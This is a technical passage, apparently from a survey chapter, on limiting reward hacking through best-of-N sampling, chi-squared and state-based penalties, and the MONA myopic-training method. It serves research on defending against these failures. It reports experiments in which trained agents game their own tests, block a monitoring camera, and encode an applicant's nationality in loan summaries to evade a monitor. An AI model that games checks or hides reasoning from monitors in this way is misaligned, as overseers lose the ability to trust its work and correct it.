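A policy can keep these benefits while pursuing a bad plan, because they concern ordinary performance. A reply to the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps text natural at the level of sentences, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter on Cohen and colleagues' work proposes checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole answer. The silent teacher would probably fail such a check, since a summary of its dialogue would look very strange, but a good plan that no person would have thought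 of might fail too.

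## Best-of-N sampling and stronger penalties

Best-of-N sampling and chi-squared penalties limit large increases in the probability of rare answers more tightly than a KL budget does. Comparing them with KL penalties shows that how much performance a system loses depends on how its designers measure distance from the base policy.

### How best-of-N works

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and uses extra computation on each prompt. The system draws N answers independently from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

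Best-of-N sampling can return an answer only if it is among the N draws. Each draw produces answer a with probability π₀(a), so the chance of drawing it at least once is at most N · π₀(a). The likelihood ratio between best-of-N and π₀ therefore cannot exceed N for any answer.

To find the KL divergence, let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer, and suppose that there are no ties and no single answer is common. The answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so

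π(a) / π₀(a) = N · u^(N−1)

Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio under the new policy gives

KL = ∫ N · u^(N−1) · ln( N · u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for the whole family of Rényi divergences. At α = 2, the bound implies an average likelihood ratio of at most N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2.

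Researchers often use the KL formula to plot reward against distance, but when answers tie or repeat, the formula gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a case in which the formula grows without limit while the actual divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. In the toy traffic problem, where most draws are ordinary driving, best-of-10 has a divergence of 0.90 nats, compared with the formula's 1.40.

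### Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer

With N = 10, best-of-N has the same cap on likelihood ratios as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it approaches the cap only for answers near the very top of the ranking.

| Position in the base policy's ranking | Likelihood ratio, best-of-10 | Likelihood ratio, 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 80th percentile | 1.3 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 6.3 | 10 |
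| 99th percentile | 9.1 | 10 |
| Top | 10 | 10 |

Best-of-10 returns an answer from the top tenth 65 percent of the time, while the quantilizer always does. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, best-of-10 averages about 91 and the quantilizer averages 95. The worst-case harm is the same for both, so best-of-10 gets less proxy reward than Taylor's theorem shows is possible at that level of harm.

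Best-of-N has only one setting. A larger N finds better answers if the proxy is right, but it also raises the cap and makes it more likely that the draws include an answer the proxy badly overrates. In the traffic problem, the true reward peaks at N = 10:

| N | Probability of blocking the ramp | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 1.54 |
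| 20 | 0.18 | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 3.63 | −2.07 |

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, and let C be the coverage of a good policy that one would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

C/N + ε · √N

The first term shrinks as the draws become more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as the proxy's errors have more influence on which answer is selected. It may be impossible to know where the two terms balance for a particular prompt.

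### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence is the new policy's average likelihood ratio minus one:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π₀(a) − 1

It grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. Suppose a policy gives one particular answer 1 percent of the time and scales all the others down equally:

| Base probability of the answer | Likelihood ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
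|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |

If the answer is a hundred times rarer under the base policy, the KL divergence slightly more than doubles, but the chi-squared divergence grows about a hundredfold.

A chi-squared budget of B therefore gives a better guarantee about rare events than a KL budget does. If an event has probability p under the base policy, its new probability can be at most p + √(B · p · (1 − p)). With B = 1.72, the chi-squared divergence of a quantilizer that uses one nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of 0.0013, compared with 0.095 under a KL budget of one nat and 0.0000027 under the quantilizer.

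The penalty also has a direct connection to the proxy's errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every policy satisfies

average error under π ≤ ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀) )

Subtracting the right-hand side from the expected proxy reward gives a lower bound on the expected true reward. An agent that penalizes chi-squared divergence is therefore pessimistic, since it allows for the largest error consistent with what its designers know. As the heavy-tailed examples showed, no similar bound holds for KL divergence when errors can be arbitrarily large.

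Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimization happens because preference data contain too little information or because algorithms use the data badly. They find that the algorithms are at least part of the cause. They change one line of direct preference optimization to add a chi-squared penalty, and prove that the trained model performs comparably to any policy the data cover well. The proof assumes that people's comparisons reflect a hidden score for each answer. They also show that no such guarantee is possible for preferences without that structure.

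### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' best-of-N paper applies the same penalty without any training. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to sample from the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence:

π(a) = π₀(a) · max( 0, (r(a) − λ)/β )

Here λ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below λ never appear. Above λ, the likelihood ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

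The algorithm draws N answers, gives each a score r, and finds the λ at which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average to 1. It then goes through a set of draws and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have. It returns the first answer it accepts, or a fresh draw from the base policy if it accepts none.

For example, suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The algorithm accepts these answers with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 when it reaches them. Best-of-4 would always return the answer that scores 0.8.

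In this design, the level of caution does not depend on the amount of computation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any N, no likelihood ratio in the target policy can exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1. Drawing more answers only brings the algorithm closer to its target. At the same β, the matching KL policy could have likelihood ratios of up to about 22,000, and sampling from it this way could take a similar number of draws.

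Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough, the shortfall from a good policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β

The guarantee does not depend on N, so extra computation cannot make it worse. With the best β, the shortfall is of order (C · ε²)^(1/2), which matches a lower bound for every algorithm of this kind. Best-of-N with the best N has a bound of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), and on some problems no choice of N improves on that rate in ε. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions are about 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

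The theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so if the algorithm starts well above that level, its true reward can still fall as N grows. Designers must also choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε, which they usually do not know.

### Experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sets of questions with checkable answers: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). They generated about 20,000 answers per question and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the base model Mistral-7B, with up to 8,192 draws per question. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from that model.

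| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| Armo-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all, and pessimism turned the loss into a small gain. With Armo-RM, the largest, pessimism reduced accuracy somewhat. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K question and found that Armo-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so strong selection was safe there and pessimism was unnecessary.

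The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because it uses the best β for pessimism but fixes N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When N was also tuned, the two methods performed about equally. The theory predicts this for pass-or-fail tasks, where the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. In such cases, best-of-N has nearly the same guarantee as the pessimistic algorithm. A smaller test on 128 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts was too noisy to show a difference between them. So far, the main practical advantage of pessimism is that developers can use more computation without having to find the N at which performance starts to fall.

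### Other ways to separate computation from caution

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different ranking by measuring success with the win rate, which is how often an answer beats one from the base policy in a direct comparison. Unlike average reward, which can depend heavily on a few extreme scores, the win rate depends only on which answer is better. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than a simpler alternative.

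The simpler alternative is a quantilizer that picks at random from the top N/M of the N draws, where M is a fixed level of caution. With M = 10, it picks from the top 100 of 1,000 draws or the top 800 of 8,000, and the likelihood ratios stay close to or below 10 either way. Sriraman and Block derive this rule by penalizing any probability above M times the base policy's, and prove that more draws never weaken its guarantee. But they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers can tune N, since both methods need one well-chosen setting.

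Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed penalty suits every prompt. When high scores are very rare, a chi-squared penalty is too conservative to pick them out, and exponential weighting works better. When many answers score close to the maximum, exponential weighting adds risk for little gain. Their method uses the top scores to estimate which case applies to a prompt, then chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared. In tests with up to 1,024 draws, InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early, while the adaptive method reached a higher true reward and did not later decline as best-of-N did. The estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 draws.

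### Pessimism about individual answers

A chi-squared penalty treats two equally rare answers with the same score alike, even if the reward model scores one much more reliably than the other. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower each answer's score by an estimate of how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward and choose the answer with the highest adjusted score.

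The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was OASST. The researchers trained the small network only on the base model's answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell gives the percent accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
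| Reward model minus unfamiliarity | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, this method beat best-of-N even at the best N for each task, so the extra caution improved peak performance. On the two harder sets, the system did best without the reward model, which suggests that OASST's scores were misleading there.

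The method's accuracy depends on how well the signal detects unfamiliar answers. When a random network's representation replaced the reward model's, peak accuracy on GSM8K never rose above that of ordinary best-of-N. Larger predictor networks reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but led to worse selections, probably because they also predicted the representations of unusual answers well.

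Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the adjusted score moved it to 996th. But that answer had also ignored the required format, which familiar answers tend to follow. The method leaves the cap on likelihood ratios at N, because it still returns the highest-scoring of N answers. An exploit that looks familiar could therefore become up to N times as common.

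### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

In tasks with many steps, designers must also choose which distribution the penalty applies to. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated giving insulin to diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit over time.

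Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. They prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · ( (gain in proxy reward)/σ′ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and both gains are relative to that policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy cannot be reward hacking by their definition. For the traffic quantilizer with q = 0.2, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.48. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a bound.

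The chi-squared divergence between the states the two policies visit is hard to calculate. The method therefore trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates the likelihood ratios from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. In the language model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

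| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
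| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained |

In the glucose task, moving the penalty from actions to states mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about 86 percent of the possible improvement. Chi-squared was usually a little better than KL and worked over a wider range of penalty strengths, but the best result in the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

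A chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt has no later states to reach, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. The distinction will matter more for language models that work through many steps and use tools.

### How much of the cost comes from the penalty

The glucose results show that a restriction can be costly without being necessary for safety. A system limited by a penalty on actions gave up nearly all the available improvement, and a better-placed penalty recovered most of it with the same proxy and the same base policy. The toy traffic problem allows a cleaner comparison, because we can adjust each method until it blocks the ramp about 10 percent of the time:

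| Method | Setting | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 1.07 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.31 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 3.10 | 2.20 |

All four methods have nearly the same risk, yet the quantilizer gets about twice as much true reward as the KL penalty. Judging by the KL penalty alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much true reward has to be given up for safety.

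The ranking would change if the action with the highest proxy reward were not the harmful one. The best restriction depends on what the designers know about the proxy's errors. A cap on likelihood ratios suits a hidden harm with a known average, and a chi-squared penalty suits a known mean squared error. In the experiments on mathematics questions, more careful methods improved little on best-of-N sampling when the reward model was accurate and N was well tuned.

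A better restriction also cannot remove the whole shortfall. In the traffic problem, a policy that blocks the ramp 10 percent of the time can earn at most 2.20, which the quantilizer already earns by spacing the cars the other 90 percent of the time. The remaining shortfall of 0.80 comes from the proxy's error about blocking, and removing it requires better information about the true reward.

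## Myopic objectives: training a system to look only one step ahead

A myopic objective limits how far into the future rewards count during training, so training gives the system no reason to prepare now for a later reward. Myopic objectives are mainly meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as blocking a sensor and then collecting rewards that the sensor would have prevented. Quantilizers and divergence penalties limit how far a system departs from a base policy instead.

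### How ordinary training rewards preparation

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that the agent can expect afterwards:

value of action a in state s = r(s, a) + E[ γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the next two steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training credits each reward to the steps before it, so if an episode ends well, the earlier actions become more probable, even those that earned nothing at the time. A chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece this way. A myopic objective sets γ to zero, which leaves only r(s, a).

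Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its score for the program depends on how well the program does on those tests. With invented numbers:

| Tests written in step 1 | Reward for the tests | Best reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Easy | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Ordinary training leads the agent to write easy tests because they bring the higher total, while myopic training leads it to write thorough ones because they earn 5 in the first step and easy ones earn 4. In the second step, the myopic agent still writes the program that scores best on the tests it has. The only difference is that the program's score no longer affects which tests the agent writes.

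*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the easy-test strategy multi-step reward hacking, which it defines as needing at least two steps to get the high total reward, with no single step being enough. Here, a sloppy program would fail thorough tests, and easy tests earn little until a program passes them.

### A myopic objective can produce a far-sighted policy

Myopia in this sense is a property of the training objective, and the trained policy can still take later steps into account. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people whose text they imitate planned ahead.

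Training can teach an agent foresight in two ways. It can credit earlier steps for later rewards, or someone can give a step a high reward immediately because they expect it to be useful. A myopic objective allows only the second. Without it, a myopic agent would learn little about tasks whose early steps earn nothing by themselves.

Paul Christiano proposed using the second route in 2014 and called the resulting systems approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. An action must look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of decisions. The proposal's main attraction is that an agent with a careless overseer would probably behave carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal might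 pursue that goal against its designers' wishes.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a longer horizon with a physical barrier. Its boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward over one episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can plan within the episode, but any power it gained in the outside world would come too late to increase that episode's reward. The argument holds only if the room contains the agent's influence until the episode ends.

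### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind that turns the idea of approval into a reward. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward from the environment. The second is the approval reward, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without looking at what the step leads to.

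Approval can come from a person's ratings, a model of human preferences, a hand-written rule or an AI system that judges steps by written principles. It can also come from slower sources, such as a research project, because developers can wait for the result before training. To apply the method, developers collect episodes as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval reward to each step and train on the steps separately.

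Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval reward equals what an optimal policy would go on to earn after the step. They also prove that if the approval reward equals what a particular expert would go on to earn, MONA earns at least as much as the expert from every state, and can do better than imitation. This is because the agent picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, and choosing steps this way in every state cannot lower the total.

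Both theorems are about the environment's reward, which may be a bad proxy. The overseer's approval has to reflect what the overseer wants, because an overseer who accurately predicted how much reward a reward-hacking policy would get, and approved steps on that basis, would train the agent to hack.

### Which later states the agent has an incentive to control

The central theorem uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity X if it could score higher by controlling X directly. Earlier work showed that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through X, to something the agent is maximizing.

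In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i affects the state it produces, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent is maximizing all of those rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later state. Under MONA, only two chains end in something that the decision is meant to maximize:

aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward

aᵢ → sᵢ → approval reward

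The agent therefore has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step, but no later state or reward. It still has a reason to make its current step look better than it is, but not to make the overseer easier to fool later.

This is a weaker kind of result than Taylor's bound for quantilizers, which puts a numerical limit on expected harm. The theorem identifies what the objective rewards, but a policy can still do harm that the objective doesn't reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that accidentally prepares a hack because the preparation happened to look good by itself. The hack might then take only one more step.

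### Writing tests and then programs

The first of three experiments resembles the example above. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short Python problems, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. It already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement during training by telling it that it was a bad programmer and asking for incorrect solutions.

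A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for correctness and valid inputs, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The reward for the tests had one tenth of the weight of the program's reward. The researchers measured true reward with high-quality tests that the agent never saw. They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards for both.

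The ordinary agents earned more observed reward but did much worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, such agents usually wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Both kinds of agent tried the hacking strategy during training, but only the ordinary agents learned it.

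The experiment clearly shows that cutting the link between the steps can prevent this hack. It provides less evidence about approval, because the rating for tests ignored coverage and gave the agent no particular reason to write varied ones. The variety probably came from the model's existing tendencies. A base model that tended to write ten identical tests might have kept doing so under MONA.

### Deciding on loans without using nationality

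In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The designers did not want nationality to affect the decision. A second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored the summary and penalized any mention or hint of nationality.

The applications were synthetic. The researchers constructed them so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

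0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.4

and one that used it could reach 1. Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, so the ordinary agents must have been using nationality. Yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality indirectly, through the way they worded the summary.

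To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the decision that counted as correct the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' hardly changed.

The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality even though it earned more for mentioning it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. Concealment can therefore appear even when nothing in the current training rewards it.

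The researchers also tested whether the hack needed cooperation between the two steps. They gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the ordinary agents had only a small advantage over the untrained copy, so their summaries would have swayed almost any reader. The advantage grew as the agents became better at reading in the second step what they had hidden in the first, which shows that the hack started as a single-step one and developed into a multi-step one.

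The loan task also shows how much reward myopia can sacrifice. MONA gave up as much as 0.6 points of reward per decision, which was desirable because those points came from discrimination. But it would have lost just as much if the hidden signal had been a legitimate sign of creditworthiness that no human had noticed.

### A gridworld with a camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can put both boxes in the hole and score twice.

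| | First box in the hole | Second box in the hole | Each step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | +1 | +1 | −0.01 |
| True reward | +1 | −1 | −0.01 |

Blocking the camera therefore raises the observed reward from almost 1 to almost 2, and lowers the true reward from almost 1 to slightly below 0. The environment is small enough to solve exactly, so Farquhar and colleagues could find the best policy for any horizon. They simulated approval by calculating the value of each step under a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random noise to represent a less reliable overseer.

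With perfect approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained neural networks with the PPO algorithm and averaged over ten trials. Under MONA, a network that already blocked the camera every time unlearned the hack about as fast as a new network learned the task. This shows that MONA can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

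However, the overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good. Its approval came from a policy that performed perfectly under the true reward, and in most applications nobody has such a policy.

The researchers also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents given ordinary training tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion to prevent and the experiment could not test MONA.

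### Choosing how far ahead to look

Using a horizon of M steps is intermediate between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent maximizes the environment's rewards over the next M steps, plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up. Rewards beyond the horizon have no weight, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards gradually.

In the gridworld, agents trained with too short a horizon M failed the task. Agents with a longer horizon did it as intended, and those with a still longer one blocked the camera. The horizons at which behaviour changed depended on the quality of the approval. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for good performance. Noisier approval required a longer horizon, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking.

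Agents with no approval reward also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. A poor overseer can therefore be worse for safety than none, although an agent with no overseer is less capable.

How far ahead an agent can safely look also depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system would not know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess conservatively.

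Changing the horizon has less orderly effects than changing a quantilizer's q. Planning over the whole task always gives the highest total proxy reward, but extending the horizon only part of the way can lower it. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and earns 91, while a two-step agent chooses a different path for the reward at its middle step and earns −91 in total. Safety need not change steadily either. With a horizon of more than one step, later rewards influence how the agent learns to act in later steps, which affects the value of its current step. The researchers expect this indirect influence to be less harmful than full optimization but say its effects are hard to predict.

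### Hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could more easily decide whether to approve a step after seeing what it led to. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result as the approval reward. Although the agent's training was still myopic and the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy according to the applicant's nationality. As before, changing the nationality changed the decisions.

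Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What the agent could gain from |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps that the overseer could build on |
| Forecasts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster foresees but does not report |
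| Finishes the task themselves and checks the result | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | The same hacks as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The three main experiments used the second method. With the third method, a more accurate forecast can reduce safety. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score and drive up the price. An overseer who relied on the price would then approve of the summary without knowing why traders expected it to score well.

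### What the method gives up

In the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought the program's 37th move was a blunder, but later recognized it as brilliant. If AlphaGo had learned from expert approval given before the outcome was known, the experts would probably have rated the move poorly, and the program would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback of the method.

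In Go, discouraging plans that people can't follow would make the system no safer, because the rules define winning exactly and the proxy is therefore the true reward. In most other tasks, such a plan might be a brilliant discovery or an exploit of a flawed proxy, and the overseer cannot tell which. MONA discourages both, and whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the exploits could be, how valuable the discoveries are and how likely training is to find each.

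An agent trained with MONA can still follow plans that people wouldn't have thought of, because recognizing a good step is often easier than inventing it, and the agent can explain its reasoning before the overseer gives approval. It can also carry out familiar kinds of plan much faster than people can. But explanations also give the agent another way to make a bad step look good.

Relying on forecasts also means giving up information from actual outcomes. If an agent sends an email to a client, an overseer using MONA has to judge immediately whether it will help. In ordinary training, developers can wait for the client's reply before giving a reward, and training will credit that reward to the email. Myopic methods lose most where outcomes are quick and easy to check, as in games and much of programming. For a plan that takes decades, any training method would need forecasts, because nobody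 can wait for the outcome.

### When its designers think the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They judged that developers could usually detect reward hacking and could correct it before it did serious harm. They advised improving monitoring first. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger once systems became capable enough to hide their hacks or resist correction.

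They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it, because the agent learns whatever both passes the monitor and earns a high final reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't reinforce hiding something from the monitor in an earlier step.

At least one major developer still relied on detection in late 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a pair of language models, describes regular audits of the agents' work during reinforcement learning. When an automated grader confirmed a hack, the system set the reward for that attempt to zero, and the developers used the audit findings to repair the training tasks. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. That is a good result for hacks the grader could recognize, but it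 doesn't measure the others, which MONA is meant to prevent.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents. It also describes a related drawback of limiting the optimization pressure on a model's written reasoning so that the reasoning remains a reliable guide to what the model is doing. Some researchers call this drawback a monitorability tax.

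### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

The gridworld results depended on approval from a policy that already solved the task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the overseer instead has to learn its judgments from examples. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the first probability minus the second as the approval reward.

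| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows offer only limited confirmation of the original contrast, because Heath took them from result files the MONA researchers had released, though he did rerun the exact, non-neural version of the experiment. The third row is new. None of his runs with learned approval returned to strong reward hacking, but even the best agent failed the task about 88 percent of the time.

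The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole has little chance to block the camera and push in two. The best run also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have found errors in the classifiers and begun to hack. We would learn much more about MONA by finding out which happens than we do from the pilot, since any practical overseer will have to learn from limited data.

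The classifiers also came close to violating MONA's restriction. They learned from complete episodes which steps tend to lead to which outcomes. Their forecast for a step does not use that step's own outcome, but it depends on the outcomes of similar steps in the training data.

### A single step can be enough

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits in one step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some early runs, and the penalty for long programs later removed the incentive to do it. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is another example, since each flattering answer earns its reward immediately.

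They reply that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation and fewer chances to reach situations no human has seen. Designers can also choose the size of a step, which should be the largest they can evaluate accurately but too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Other methods, such as giving human evaluators AI assistance, can then deal with the remaining hacks.

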